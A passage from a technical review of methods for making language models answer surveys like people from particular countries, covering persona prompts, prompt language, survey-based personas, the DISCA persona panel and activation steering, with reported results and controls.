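This is a problem for the selection account. If a model has a Jordanian character available, it should be able to answer as that character about as accurately as it can describe Jordanians from outside. One possible reply is that post-training causes the difference. Developers train a model to keep to the Assistant's values, and some of those values may persist when it plays someone else, whereas the Assistant can predict a third person's answer without endorsing it. Running both prompts on a base model, with the question embedded in a document, would help to decide between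 these explanations.

Naming a country also affected some subjects much more than others. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey fell by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, compared with 0.073 overall. The results were worst on questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 failed to reproduce the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report, and it overstated Indian respondents' trust. So the model has learned that Jordanians are religious, but it has learned much less about how people in different countries regard their courts, parliaments and elections.

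Models trained for a particular region did not always respond better to the prompt. When asked to predict the answers of Egyptian, Jordanian and Moroccan respondents, Jais, an Arabic-centred model with 8 billion parameters, moved slightly further from their actual answers, while all four general models moved closer. On Russia, YandexGPT gained 0.020 when answering as a Russian, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.012, but fell well behind when predicting a Russian's answer. Both regional models are probably much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of regional training data.

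### Prompt language as an implicit cue

The language a user writes in is a hint about their country even when the prompt doesn't name one. A model asked a question in Chinese might answer more as Chinese people would, especially if it learned the language from text they wrote. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model can express different values in Chinese and in English. The hint is useful only if those differences resemble the ones between Chinese people and English speakers.

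*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that changing the prompt's language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a culture did, but much less of the change was toward the national survey answers. For each World Values Survey question, the correlation between the models' answers for the eleven countries and the national averages was 0.23 on average when only the language varied and 0.44 when an English prompt named the culture. On Hofstede's dimensions, the figures were 0.10 and 0.53. Switching to the local language also moved three of the four newer models in the table above away from the survey answers.

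Combining the cues did not help either. Prompts that named the culture in its own language had correlations of 0.38 and 0.28 on the two surveys, lower than those of the English prompts. When the researchers instead correlated a model's answers across questions with the target country's, the combination scored 0.57 and the English prompts 0.55, almost the same. These models were trained on more text in English than in any other language, and they may have learned more about Egypt or Turkey from English text than from Arabic or Turkish.

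The best evidence for an effect of language comes from *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), which gave Hofstede's questionnaire to four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models in English and in Simplified Chinese. Switching to Chinese without naming a country reduced the models' combined distance from China by 15%. Naming China reduced it by 30% in English and by 22% in Chinese, so here too naming the country worked better in English. GPT-4.1, however, matched China best when asked in Chinese with no country named. Both DeepSeek models remained closer to the United States than to China under every combination of language and prompt, despite their Chinese developer.

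Part of the disagreement about the effect of prompt language comes from averaging across languages. In the eleven-country data, Chinese prompts raised the correlation with China by 0.11 relative to prompts in other languages, which is consistent with Luther and Brown. Russian prompts lowered the correlation with Russia by 0.10. Hindi prompts raised the correlation with India by 0.17, more than the 0.10 from naming India in English. Testing only Chinese or Hindi would therefore suggest that prompting in a country's language raises the correlation with that country, while testing only Russian would suggest the opposite. In all of the studies, naming the country was the stronger cue on average.

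Language is an ambiguous cue even for a model that makes good use of it. Arabic could indicate Egypt, Jordan or Morocco, and English could indicate Kenya as well as Britain. Translation also changes some of the questions. In the German survey, "having casual sex" becomes something closer to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, so a model prompted in English answers a milder question than the Germans did.

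The *explicit–implicit gap* is the difference between a model's performance when a prompt names a culture and when it only implies one. In practice, a user in Cairo who writes in Arabic gets at best a small part of the adjustment that a researcher gets by naming Egypt. Stating the user's nationality does not reliably close the gap, as the results for "I am from…" show. It is also debatable whether stating a nationality should change the answer, since someone who asks an assistant's opinion of divorce may not want the majority view in their country.

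### How the answers go wrong

A common failure is that the prompt moves the model past the country's actual position. For example, it led Durmus and colleagues' model to overestimate how many Russians condemn sex before marriage. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied most between countries, with average ranges of 76 and 73 points per dimension, but neither model was among the three closest to the real scores. Luther and Brown conclude that both had moved too far. The tested models also gave India and China the highest levels of national pride, which pulled the long-term orientation scores away from the human ones.

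The exaggeration was easier to see when the models wrote more than a number. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, and it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade". These are anecdotes, but they suggest that naming a country partly elicits a foreigner's image of it. A model could learn that image from English text, even if little of its training data was written by Dutch or Russian people.

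Simulated respondents also vary too little. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the researchers ran each prompt twelve times, ten of them at a setting that allows random variation. On average, 87% of the replies to a question were identical to the most common one, from 76% for Llama to 94% for Gemini. A prompt that asks for a typical Dutch person might reasonably get the same answer every time, but it is an error to treat those answers as a sample of Dutch people, who disagree with one another a great deal.

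On some questions, the simulated countries are also too similar. One measure of this is the standard deviation of the national averages divided by their mean. For the justifiability of homosexuality, it was 0.59 among the human populations but 0.29 among the models' answers to English prompts that named a culture. For abortion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.18. On the importance of religion, however, the simulated countries differed slightly more than the real ones, at 0.41 compared with 0.37. The models can evidently produce large differences between countries, so something specific seems to reduce the differences on homosexuality and abortion. Safety training that discourages intolerant statements is a plausible cause, though these data can't confirm it.

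Naming a culture generally made the ten models more willing to answer. They gave a usable reply to 90% of questions when the prompt assigned no role, and to 97% when an English prompt named a culture. Questions about national pride and abortion had the lowest rates of usable replies. Without a role, some models alternated between answering as a person and as a machine. For example, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the ground that an AI doesn't need any. A study that used such answers as its default would attribute to the country's name a change that any human role would have produced. This is a good reason to compare a person from a named country with a human being whose country isn't specified, as Tao and colleagues did.

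Refusals remain a problem for some newer models. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, GPT-5.4 gave usable answers to 97% of the prediction questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 79%. Its refusals were concentrated in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, Russian and Hindi. Gemini's 20% closure figure therefore excludes many answers for the countries where the defaults need the most correction.

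Finally, prompting brings little or no improvement for some countries, including those nearest the default. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's distance from Britain fell by only 0.010, from Canada by 0.018 and from the United States by 0.025, while Qwen moved away from all three. About 40% of Qwen's answers for these countries got worse, and only a quarter improved.

Japan had much more room for improvement, and its combined distance on Hofstede's questionnaire fell by 19%. But real Japanese respondents score very high on the dimension Hofstede called masculinity, which concerns competition and achievement, while the models gave Japan a low score that did not change when the prompt named the country. Fine-tuning on Japanese answers could therefore outperform a prompt on this dimension.

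## Prompts that add reasoning steps or survey data

Besides naming a country, a prompt can make the model reason for longer about what it learned in training or supply facts about the country's people. Only a gain from extra reasoning is clear evidence of what the model had already learned, because a model given a survey profile may just repeat it.

Even when a prompt is full of survey data, the model still has to infer some things, such as what a deeply religious person is likely to think about divorce. For each method, we therefore have to separate the information in the prompt from what the model added.

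### Anthropological prompting

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) introduced anthropological prompting, a method modelled on ethnographic fieldwork, in which an anthropologist spends a long time among a group of people to learn how they see the world. To test it, the researchers had models answer 30 World Values Survey questions as particular respondents rather than as an average Egyptian or American. Each persona gave a respondent's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. One was a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum with a higher education, who considered himself lower middle class. The researchers chose 303 respondents from each country and paired each Egyptian with an American who had the same traits apart from region.

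The ordinary persona prompt contained this description and a question, and asked for the number of an option. The anthropological prompt began with seven considerations:

- insiders and outsiders think about a question in different ways;
- answers depend on where people come from, where they live, what language they speak and who their relatives are;
- personal values and experience shape how people see daily life;
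- income, family wealth and class also affect answers;
- no culture is better than another;
- age and place matter;
- people respond to the exact phrasing of a question.

The model then had to write a paragraph of reasoning based on these considerations before choosing an option. The list contains no facts about Egypt, so anything specific to Egypt in that paragraph came from the model.

AlKhamissi and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. One score is the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's. The other gives partial credit on ordered scales:

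score = 1 − |model's answer − respondent's answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a four-point scale, an answer that is one step off scores 0.67. The researchers excluded every case in which the paired Egyptian and American gave the same answer, so the scores reflect how well a model can tell the two countries apart.

When GPT-3.5 answered in English as Egyptian respondents, exact matches rose from 24.4% with the ordinary prompt to 28.4% with the anthropological prompt, and the partial-credit score rose from 0.483 to 0.510. The ordinary prompt had an advantage, since its answer was the majority choice among five responses, while the anthropological prompt produced only one. The rise in exact matches is the better evidence because partial credit rewards answers near the middle of a scale.

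The anthropological prompt closed only about 15% of the gap between the two countries, since GPT-3.5 scored about 0.66 on the American respondents with an ordinary English prompt. Asking the ordinary questions in Arabic helped about as much, raising exact matches from 23.4% to 28.6% and the partial-credit score from 0.471 to 0.502. (The Arabic comparison averages over four wordings of each question, while the anthropological prompt was tested with one.) These results suggest that GPT-3.5 contained some information about Egyptians that an English persona prompt failed to bring out, and that anthropological concepts were only one way of reaching it.

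The anthropological prompt also narrowed two gaps seen with ordinary persona prompts, which matched upper-middle-class respondents better than poorer ones and highly educated respondents better than less educated ones. However, only 25 of the 303 personas were lower class and only seven had a lower level of education, so the education result is based on very few people.

This was a narrow test, with one model from 2023, one target country and one prompt language. It also changed two things at once. The anthropological prompt added the seven considerations and asked for reasoning first, whereas the ordinary prompt asked for an immediate answer. Libovický's results suggest that how a model generates its answer can matter a great deal on its own. A control prompt that asked for a paragraph of reasoning without mentioning anthropology would show whether the seven considerations add anything.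 The experiment is worth repeating with this control on current models, many of which reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

### Personas built from survey answers

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) described people by their survey answers rather than by age, class and education, which are a rough guide to what someone believes. They had a language model write a sentence beginning with "You" for each possible answer to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A real respondent's ten answers then became a ten-sentence description, called a value persona. To simulate Ghanaian responses, they drew respondents from the Ghanaian survey, gave the model one persona at a time, recorded the probability it assigned to each option, and averaged these probabilities across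 personas.

They tested this on 35 other questions from the same survey, for ten countries and twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. Nine of the countries lie at the edges of the map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the national averages better than prompts that named the country or gave demographic traits. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear less often in training data.

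The test questions differed from the ten in the persona, so the model couldn't copy the answers. Some answers were still easy to infer. For example, how important God is to someone is closely related to how important religion is to them and how often they attend services, and views on abortion are a good guide to views on divorce. But the error decreased on most of the 35 questions, so these easy cases can't account for the whole improvement.

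Here the survey supplied the information about Ghanaians, and the model supplied knowledge of how opinions go together. Adding the respondent's nationality made a large difference to demographic personas but only a modest one to value personas. Larger models also tended to do better with both kinds of persona, but not with country names. One explanation is that models can play someone with the values of a typical Ghanaian, but the word "Ghana" doesn't reliably bring out that character. This would favor the selection account, because the poor results of prompts that only name a country would then understate the range of characters a model can play.

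Part of the gain may instead be a false shift, since averaging over many personas makes a model's answers less extreme. A wrong-country control, such as comparing Swedish personas' answers with those of real Ghanaians, would show how large a part.

The wording of the personas matters too. Abels and colleagues told the model that wrote the persona sentences to prevent broader inferences, so that opposing homosexuality, for example, would not imply being conservative about everything. Predictions were worse without this instruction. This is consistent with Libovický's finding that a model's opinions correlate too strongly with one another. How useful each question was also varied by country. Knowing whether a person put economic security before self-expression improved predictions in Japan and Sweden but made them worse in Colombia and Puerto Rico.

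Value personas still produced much less disagreement than there is in a real population. The usual remedy is to raise the model's temperature *T*, which replaces each probability *p* with one proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. This spreads the answers out, but it also moves their average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues added a correction that keeps the average fixed:

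*q* ∝ *p*^(1/*T*) · exp(*βr*)

Here *r* is the option's number, and *β* is the value that restores the original average. Suppose a model assigns 1%, 90%, 8% and 1% to four options, for an average of 2.09. Raising the temperature to 3 alone would move the average to 2.35. With the correction, the probabilities become about 19%, 58%, 17% and 6%, and the average stays at 2.09.

The researchers chose each question's temperature using human answers to all the other questions, so the temperature never depended on the answers used to test it. The calibrated distributions were much closer to the human ones. But calibration can't correct a wrong average, and the added disagreement comes from survey data rather than from any information about Ghana in the model.

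### Prompts optimised against survey distance

Researchers can also search for a prompt's wording automatically. Eren and colleagues did this with DSPy, a software library that treats a prompt as an adjustable part of a program. One language model generates instructions, the model under study answers the survey questions with them, and an optimiser (COPRO or MIPROv2) looks for the instructions that bring the answers closest to the target country's position on the map. The optimised prompts brought the answers closer than "You are a citizen of [country]" did in most but not all of the settings tested.

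An optimised prompt may contain no survey figures, but the search that produced it still uses the country's survey position to score the candidates. This can add very little information: picking the best of 64 instructions conveys at most six bits, the equivalent of six yes-or-no answers. If so little information moves a model most of the way to a country's survey position, the model must already have contained nearly everything else it needed, which would fit Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

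But information can enter the prompt in two other ways. MIPROv2 can add worked examples, which may contain the country's answers. Information can also come from the model that suggests the instructions. Eren and colleagues compared two models in this role, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. A large model could add its knowledge of Jordan to the prompt, and that knowledge would then be wrongly attributed to the model under study.

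Soft prompts can hold much more information. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that takes the place of words at the start of the input. An optimisation procedure adjusts the vectors to improve the model's answers while the model's weights stay fixed. In a model that represents each word or word fragment with 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt twenty positions long has 81,920 adjustable numbers, more than enough to store a country's answers to ten questions. A person can't tell what the vectors contain by reading them. Soft prompts are therefore closer to fine-tuning than to ordinary prompting, and a good match on the questions used to train one is weak evidence of what information the model already contained.

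Eren and colleagues measured improvement by distance on the map, which depends on only ten questions. An instruction to be devout and proud of one's country could do well on those and still lead to poor answers about trust in courts or care for elderly parents. It would be better to optimise the prompt on some questions and test it on others. Abels and colleagues used ten questions for the persona and 35 for the test, and this split would work equally well for an optimised sentence or a soft prompt.

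### A panel of personas

DISCA, the method in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, uses survey data to build a small panel of personas and combines their answers. It does not change the model's weights or activations, but it needs access to the score the model gives each answer option.

Its main test uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each dilemma presents two groups that differ in one attribute: species, gender, age, fitness, social status or number. The test describes a country's preferences with six rates, such as how often its people spare the young over the old. The misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model's six rates and the country's, with each rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The test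 covers 20 countries, with 310 dilemmas for each country, written in a language spoken there.

The four personas for a country represent people under 36, people from 36 to 55, people over 55, and the whole population. Each describes the group's average views on ten survey topics, using phrases such as "moderately religious". The model considers every dilemma once without a persona and once with each of the four. DISCA reads the scores for options A and B each time and subtracts one from the other, which gives a gap *δ* that measures how strongly the model favours one group. It repeats this with the options swapped, to cancel any preference for a letter. The average of the four personas' gaps is the consensus, and DISCA blends it with the gap that the model produced without a persona:

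*δ*(blended) = *α* · *δ*(consensus) + (1 − *α*) · *δ*(no persona) + correction

The correction comes from a search for a result that none of the personas strongly opposes. DISCA runs the search twice and shrinks the correction when the two runs disagree. This step gives the method its name, but removing the correction slightly improved the average score on all seven models tested.

The last step matters much more. DISCA keeps a running average *d* of its earlier results for the same country and mixes it into each new decision:

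*δ*(final) = *a* · *d* + (1 − *a*) · *δ*(blended)

The weight *a* is zero for the first 50 dilemmas and reaches 0.93 by the last. The running average pools all six attributes, so by the end, a decision about sparing the young or the old depends mostly on earlier decisions about other attributes, such as fitness, gender and species.

The researchers compared DISCA with other methods on Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. None of the methods used the human answers to the dilemmas.

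| Method | Information about the country | Misalignment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Language of the dilemma only | 0.454 | – |
| Survey profile in one paragraph | Survey averages | 0.452 | 0% |
| Fixed shift in the option scores | One constant per country | 0.439 | 3% |
| Activation steering | Prompts describing survey traits | 0.430 | 5% |
| Random dropout | None beyond the language | 0.403 | 11% |
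| Average of six demographic personas | Demographic descriptions | 0.364 | 20% |
| DISCA | Survey averages by age group | 0.346 | 24% |

Describing the country's values to the model in a paragraph had almost no effect. Averaging six demographic personas, without survey statistics, achieved most of DISCA's effect, but only when the persona descriptions were long. One-sentence descriptions scored 0.460, slightly worse than no prompt. The steering result comes from one layer and one strength, so a more thorough search might have improved it.

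The most revealing result comes from the dropout method, which randomly switches off parts of the network, runs the model eight times and averages the answers. It adds no information about any country, yet it achieved nearly half of DISCA's reduction. Making a model less certain can bring its answers closer to a population's, on these dilemmas as on survey questions.

The researchers measured this effect by dividing the unprompted model's gaps by a constant, which makes its choices less extreme without changing which group it favours. Dividing by 8 lowered Phi-4's misalignment to 0.381, a drop about two thirds as large as DISCA's, and did better than DISCA on four of the seven models. The comparison isn't fair, because they chose the constant using the human answers, but it shows how much of the improvement is possible without knowing how countries differ.

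Most of the method's remaining parts turned out to be unnecessary. On Phi-4, the plain average of the four personas' gaps scored 0.378. Adding the running average lowered this to 0.344, marginally better than the full method. A lower score also didn't always mean that a model's rates better reflected which considerations mattered most to people. The score for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 0.849 to 0.668 as its errors became smaller, but the correlation between its six rates and the human ones stayed at about zero.

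### How much of the gain is cultural

The wrong-country control addresses this more directly. The researchers gave DISCA the survey profile of a different country chosen at random, then the profile of the most distant country available, and kept everything else the same. They ran this control on two Qwen2.5 models rather than Phi-4.

| Misalignment | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, separate run | 0.449 | 0.468 |
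| No persona, same run as the personas | 0.423 | 0.403 |
| DISCA, right country | 0.356 | 0.395 |
| DISCA, random other country | 0.357 | 0.412 |
| DISCA, most distant country | 0.359 | 0.416 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, DISCA reduced misalignment by 0.093 from the separate run. Using a profile of the wrong country raised misalignment by only 0.001 to 0.003, so 97% to 99% of the reduction remained. Hardly any of the gain depended on the right country's values.

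Using the wrong country's profile worsened the score by about 0.02 on the 14-billion-parameter model, but the share of the gain this represents depends on the baseline. Compared with the separate run, about a quarter of the gain depended on having the right country. Compared with the answers recorded in the same run as the personas, the right profile improved the score by only 0.008 and the wrong profiles made it worse, so all of that small gain depended on having the right country. The effect of the right country is itself uncertain, since the right profile did better than the wrong one in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. Of the four comparisons, only the one with the most distant profile on the larger model had a confidence interval that excluded zero.

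The results were even less favourable when scored against randomly reassigned countries. In at least three quarters of 1,000 reassignments, the average match was as good as or better than with the true pairing.

Despite the results of these controls, survey profiles may still be useful for other tasks. Knowing that people are proud of their country and rarely sign petitions is little help in predicting whether they would save a pedestrian or a dog. Profiles should help more when the questions are closer to the survey's subject, and some evidence supports this. On NormAd, a test of whether behaviour fits a country's social norms, a survey profile raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.4%, and DISCA raised it to 57.6%. But when the question already stated the relevant norm, DISCA lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 70.8%, apparently because the general description distracted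 the model from the more useful information in the question.

On 969 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, DISCA reduced the same model's distance from national opinion by 13%, while averaging the personas' probabilities reduced it by 2%. Only DISCA used the running average, so its larger reduction may not come from better use of the survey data. On another set of 560 questions, where neither method used a running average, averaging the probabilities worked better than DISCA. On two further tests, one about the Middle East and North Africa and one based on Hofstede's dimensions, a prompt that named the country or a plain average of the personas did better than DISCA.

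## Activation steering along value directions

A prompt that describes Jordanians supplies some of the information that appears in the model's answers. A steering vector doesn't have to, because researchers can build one from texts that mention no country. If adding the vector makes the answers more traditional, the model's activations must already have distinguished traditional answers from secular ones. This doesn't show how well the steered answers match a particular country's, and researchers usually need information about the country to produce a match.

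### From paired texts to a vector

Researchers build a steering vector from paired texts that express opposite values, usually recording the activations in the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) takes them at the letter of the chosen option, where the two texts have just diverged. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes what the texts share, such as their topic. For *n* pairs, the steering vector is the mean difference:

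*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

Here *a*ᵢ⁺ are the activations for dilemma *i* with the secular option attached, and *a*ᵢ⁻ are those with the traditional option attached. When the model answers a new question, the operator adds *αv* to its activations *h*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the model processes two dilemmas:

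| Dilemma | Secular option | Traditional option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious holidays at work | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| A daughter's job abroad | (1, 5) | (−1, 6) | (2, −1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The secular option raises the first number by 2 in both dilemmas, while the differences in the second number cancel out. Suppose a new dilemma produces the activations (1, 4), and the later layers choose the secular option with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*h*₁ − 1)), where *h*₁ is the first number. Without steering, the probability is 50%. A strength of 0.5 changes the activations to (2, 4) and the probability to 73%. A strength of −0.5 changes them to (0, 4) and the probability to 27%.

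Averaging cancels only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If the secular options were always longer, the vector would also encode length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that paired texts often differ in length, syntax or format, so a vector may capture these instead of the intended concept. Randomising which option is labelled A and which B at least stops the vector from encoding the letter.

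Activation Addition, an early version of the method, computed the steering vector from a single pair of texts and added it at one position, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position as the model generates its answer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) starts steering only where the answer begins, which leaves the model's processing of the question unchanged.

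Researchers can also build a vector for a country instead of a value. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) subtracts the average activations for Western sentences from those for sentences about an African country. The steering baseline in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* uses one vector per country, taken from prompts that asked for the country's values and for the opposite values.

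There is some reason to expect such directions to exist. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, using only the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The classifier scored 53.2% on a measure that weights all countries equally, compared with 4.5% for guessing. But a model's activations can encode that a statement is about Japan even if the model can't answer as Japanese people do.

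Any disturbance to the activations might make a model less certain and so bring its answers closer to a population's. A good control is to add a random vector of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does. The wrong-country control is also useful, because a vector could outperform a random one and still work equally well for every country.

### Steering three small models toward four countries

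Dang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal contexts for the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They selected 600 and used half to build and tune the vectors and half for the final test. Two human reviewers and a language model approved 296 of the 300 test dilemmas by majority vote.

The researchers also gave 65 Vietnamese people the ten survey questions and a sample of the dilemmas. Survey answers correlated significantly with dilemma choices for six of the ten questions, and one of these correlations, for trust in other people, was negative. The dilemmas therefore don't measure quite the same thing as the survey, even though the results appear on the same map.

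The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as the target countries. For each dilemma, they used the scores the model gave to A and B to calculate the probability of the secular or self-expression option. They then rescaled the average probabilities to the survey's answer scales and placed the model on the map.

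The researchers chose dilemmas because direct survey questions had worked badly. Llama refused to answer 10% of the direct questions when the prompt only named a country, and 30% when it also described the country's values. Meanwhile, 40% of Qwen's answers stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10. With a dilemma, comparing the model's scores for the two answer letters always produces a result, though it has the drawbacks of any forced choice. All three models also looked more secular and more inclined to self-expression on the dilemmas than on the direct questions, so even their defaults depended on the question format.

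To decide where to steer, Dang and colleagues tested each layer separately at a strength of 0.2 and kept the four with the strongest and most consistent effects. These were layers 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama, 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma, and 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen. Increasing the strength moved each model along a curve on the map, and a negative strength moved it the other way. Beyond a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6, the models hardly moved further. A vector on its own can therefore bring a model close only to countries that lie near its curve.

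The researchers tested two prompts. The basic one described the model as a person born and living in the target country. The advanced one gave this person a name and stated the country's average answer to each of the ten map questions. They then combined the advanced prompt with a vector, choosing the strength that brought the model closest to the target country on held-out training dilemmas. The table shows gap closure calculated from the average distances to India, Mexico and Vietnam.

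| Model | Default distance | Basic prompt | Advanced prompt | Advanced prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.54 | 3% | 36% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.30 | −5% | 6% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.46 | 4% | 16% | 85% |

Dang and colleagues don't list the distances for the vector alone, but they report that the combination came closer on average than either the vector or the prompts did for all three models. Extracting the vector while the advanced prompt was in place gave almost the same closures, at 63%, 26% and 86%. (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares vectors for prompted and unprompted values more directly.)

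Results were mixed for Denmark, which was closer to the defaults of Gemma and Qwen than the other three countries were. Combining the advanced prompt with the vector reduced Qwen's distance from 2.08 to 0.48. Gemma's distance fell from 2.14 to 1.19 with the advanced prompt alone, but only to 1.63 when the vector was added.

The vector's effect was clearest for Vietnam. The advanced prompt alone reduced Qwen's distance only from 2.97 to 2.87, even though it stated the average Vietnamese answers. Adding the vector reduced the distance to 0.30. Qwen could evidently choose the more traditional options, but the prompt wasn't enough to make it do so. This somewhat supports the selection account, since a simple push along an existing direction produced answers that the model did not give by default.

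This result is much weaker evidence that Qwen had a Vietnamese character available. The prompt supplied the answers to the ten questions that determine a country's position on the map, and the researchers fitted the vector's strength to that position. The test dilemmas were new, but they concerned the same ten questions. Steering with India's prompt and strength, then scoring the result against Vietnam, would show how much of the gain depended on using the right country. Dang and colleagues report neither this control nor one with random vectors.

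The advanced prompt may also have been a poor baseline. It described the average Dane as "not very happy" and the average Mexican as "not at all happy". The happiness scale appears to have been reversed, because most people in both countries tell the World Values Survey that they are happy. A correct description might have done better without steering.

The averages also hide differences between settings. At a strength of 0.2, the vector for the survival versus self-expression axis moved Qwen 0.15 units toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas but 0.22 units toward survival in legal ones. These shifts almost cancelled out over all the dilemmas, so someone who checked only the average would have concluded that the vector did nothing.

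### When steering one value moves another

A vector meant to make a model more secular also tends to move it along the survival versus self-expression axis. Dang and colleagues call this *latent entanglement*, and measure it by dividing the movement on the untargeted axis by the movement on the targeted one:

*E* = |unintended movement| / |intended movement|

A ratio of 0 means that only the targeted axis moved, and a ratio of 1 means that both moved equally.

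The two-number example, where the secular vector was (2, 0), shows how this can happen. If self-expression runs along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, adding the secular vector moves the activations 2 units in the secular direction and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units in the self-expression direction. The ratio of the second shift to the first is 0.6, and it would be 0 only if the two directions were at right angles.

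With vectors alone, the average ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the advanced prompt lowered it to 0.53 for Llama, but only to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen. Llama's drop of 0.19 was no larger than the standard deviation of its result with the prompt, so it may not be reliable. In workplace dilemmas, adding the prompt raised the ratio slightly for all three models, so the prompt did not help there.

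Real countries' positions on the two axes are also correlated in the survey data, with a coefficient of 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the entanglement mirrors this relationship. If both axes have the same spread, a country that is one unit more secular than another will be about 0.47 units further toward self-expression on average. The models' ratios with vectors alone were 1.5 to 1.7 times as large. The comparison is rough because *E* ignores the direction of the unintended movement and becomes very large when the intended movement is close to zero. Still, it suggests that the models link the two kinds of values more tightly than countries do. Libovický similarly found that a model's survey answers were too strongly correlated with one another.

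A correlation of 0.474 also means that a country's position on one axis accounts for only about 22% of the variation on the other. Many Latin American countries are traditional but fairly high on self-expression, and several formerly communist countries are secular but closer to the survival end. A vector that always moves a model along both axes together will not match these countries' values at any strength.

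Whether entanglement is a fault depends partly on the purpose of steering. Someone who wants a model to play a devout person should want its views on divorce to change along with its views on God, since these usually go together in people. The persona account of Marks and colleagues predicts that related views will shift together in this way. But this is a serious problem for a developer who wants a model to show more deference to parents without changing what it says about homosexuality.

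The best evidence that some of it reflects human values comes from *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026). The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, support each other, while opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The researchers collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer. They sampled 200 questions for each of 20 values and built that value's steering vector from 90% of the sample. If the vectors capture what the values mean, those for neighbouring values should point in similar directions.

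In the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the similarities between mean-difference vectors partly matched those the theory predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Steering toward one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. The correlation fell to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version. Dang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, which may therefore reflect human value structure less well than their base models do.

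Abootorabi and colleagues also tested three methods that train a vector to produce the desired answers. These vectors changed the target value about as well as mean differences did, but their effects on other values were hard to predict. The vectors' correlations with the theory were between 0.03 and 0.12, and none was statistically significant. Moving the intended value by the right amount is therefore weak evidence that a vector captures that value as people hold it.

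Outside cultural steering, side effects have mostly been harmful. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered three models with five methods and measured 990 changes in behaviours that the steering did not target. Of these, 515 were harmful and 343 were beneficial, and the harmful changes were larger. They made up 84.3% of the total when each change was squared to give larger ones more weight. So a vector whose coupling looks reasonable on the cultural map may still have harmful effects on other behaviours.

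### Vectors learned from examples

The mean difference comes directly from the model's activations and is not optimised to produce good answers when added. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a vector on cultural examples. It also tries to reduce entanglement by steering in a different representation of the activations.

They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which nearly all are zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, whereas a single number in the original activation may contribute to many. For Gemma 2 2B, the list had about 65,000 features, of which 68 were active on average. If *E* is the encoder that produces the features and *D* is the decoder that turns them back into activations, the steered activation is:

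*h′* = *D*(ReLU(*E*(*h*) + *λv*)) + [*h* − *D*(*E*(*h*))]

The method adds the vector *v*, scaled by *λ*, to the features, and ReLU sets any negative results to zero. The term in square brackets restores whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Training changes only *v*, not the model or the autoencoder. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Training adjusts *v* so that adding it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and subtracting it does the opposite. For Gemma 2 2B, training took ten minutes on eight GPUs.

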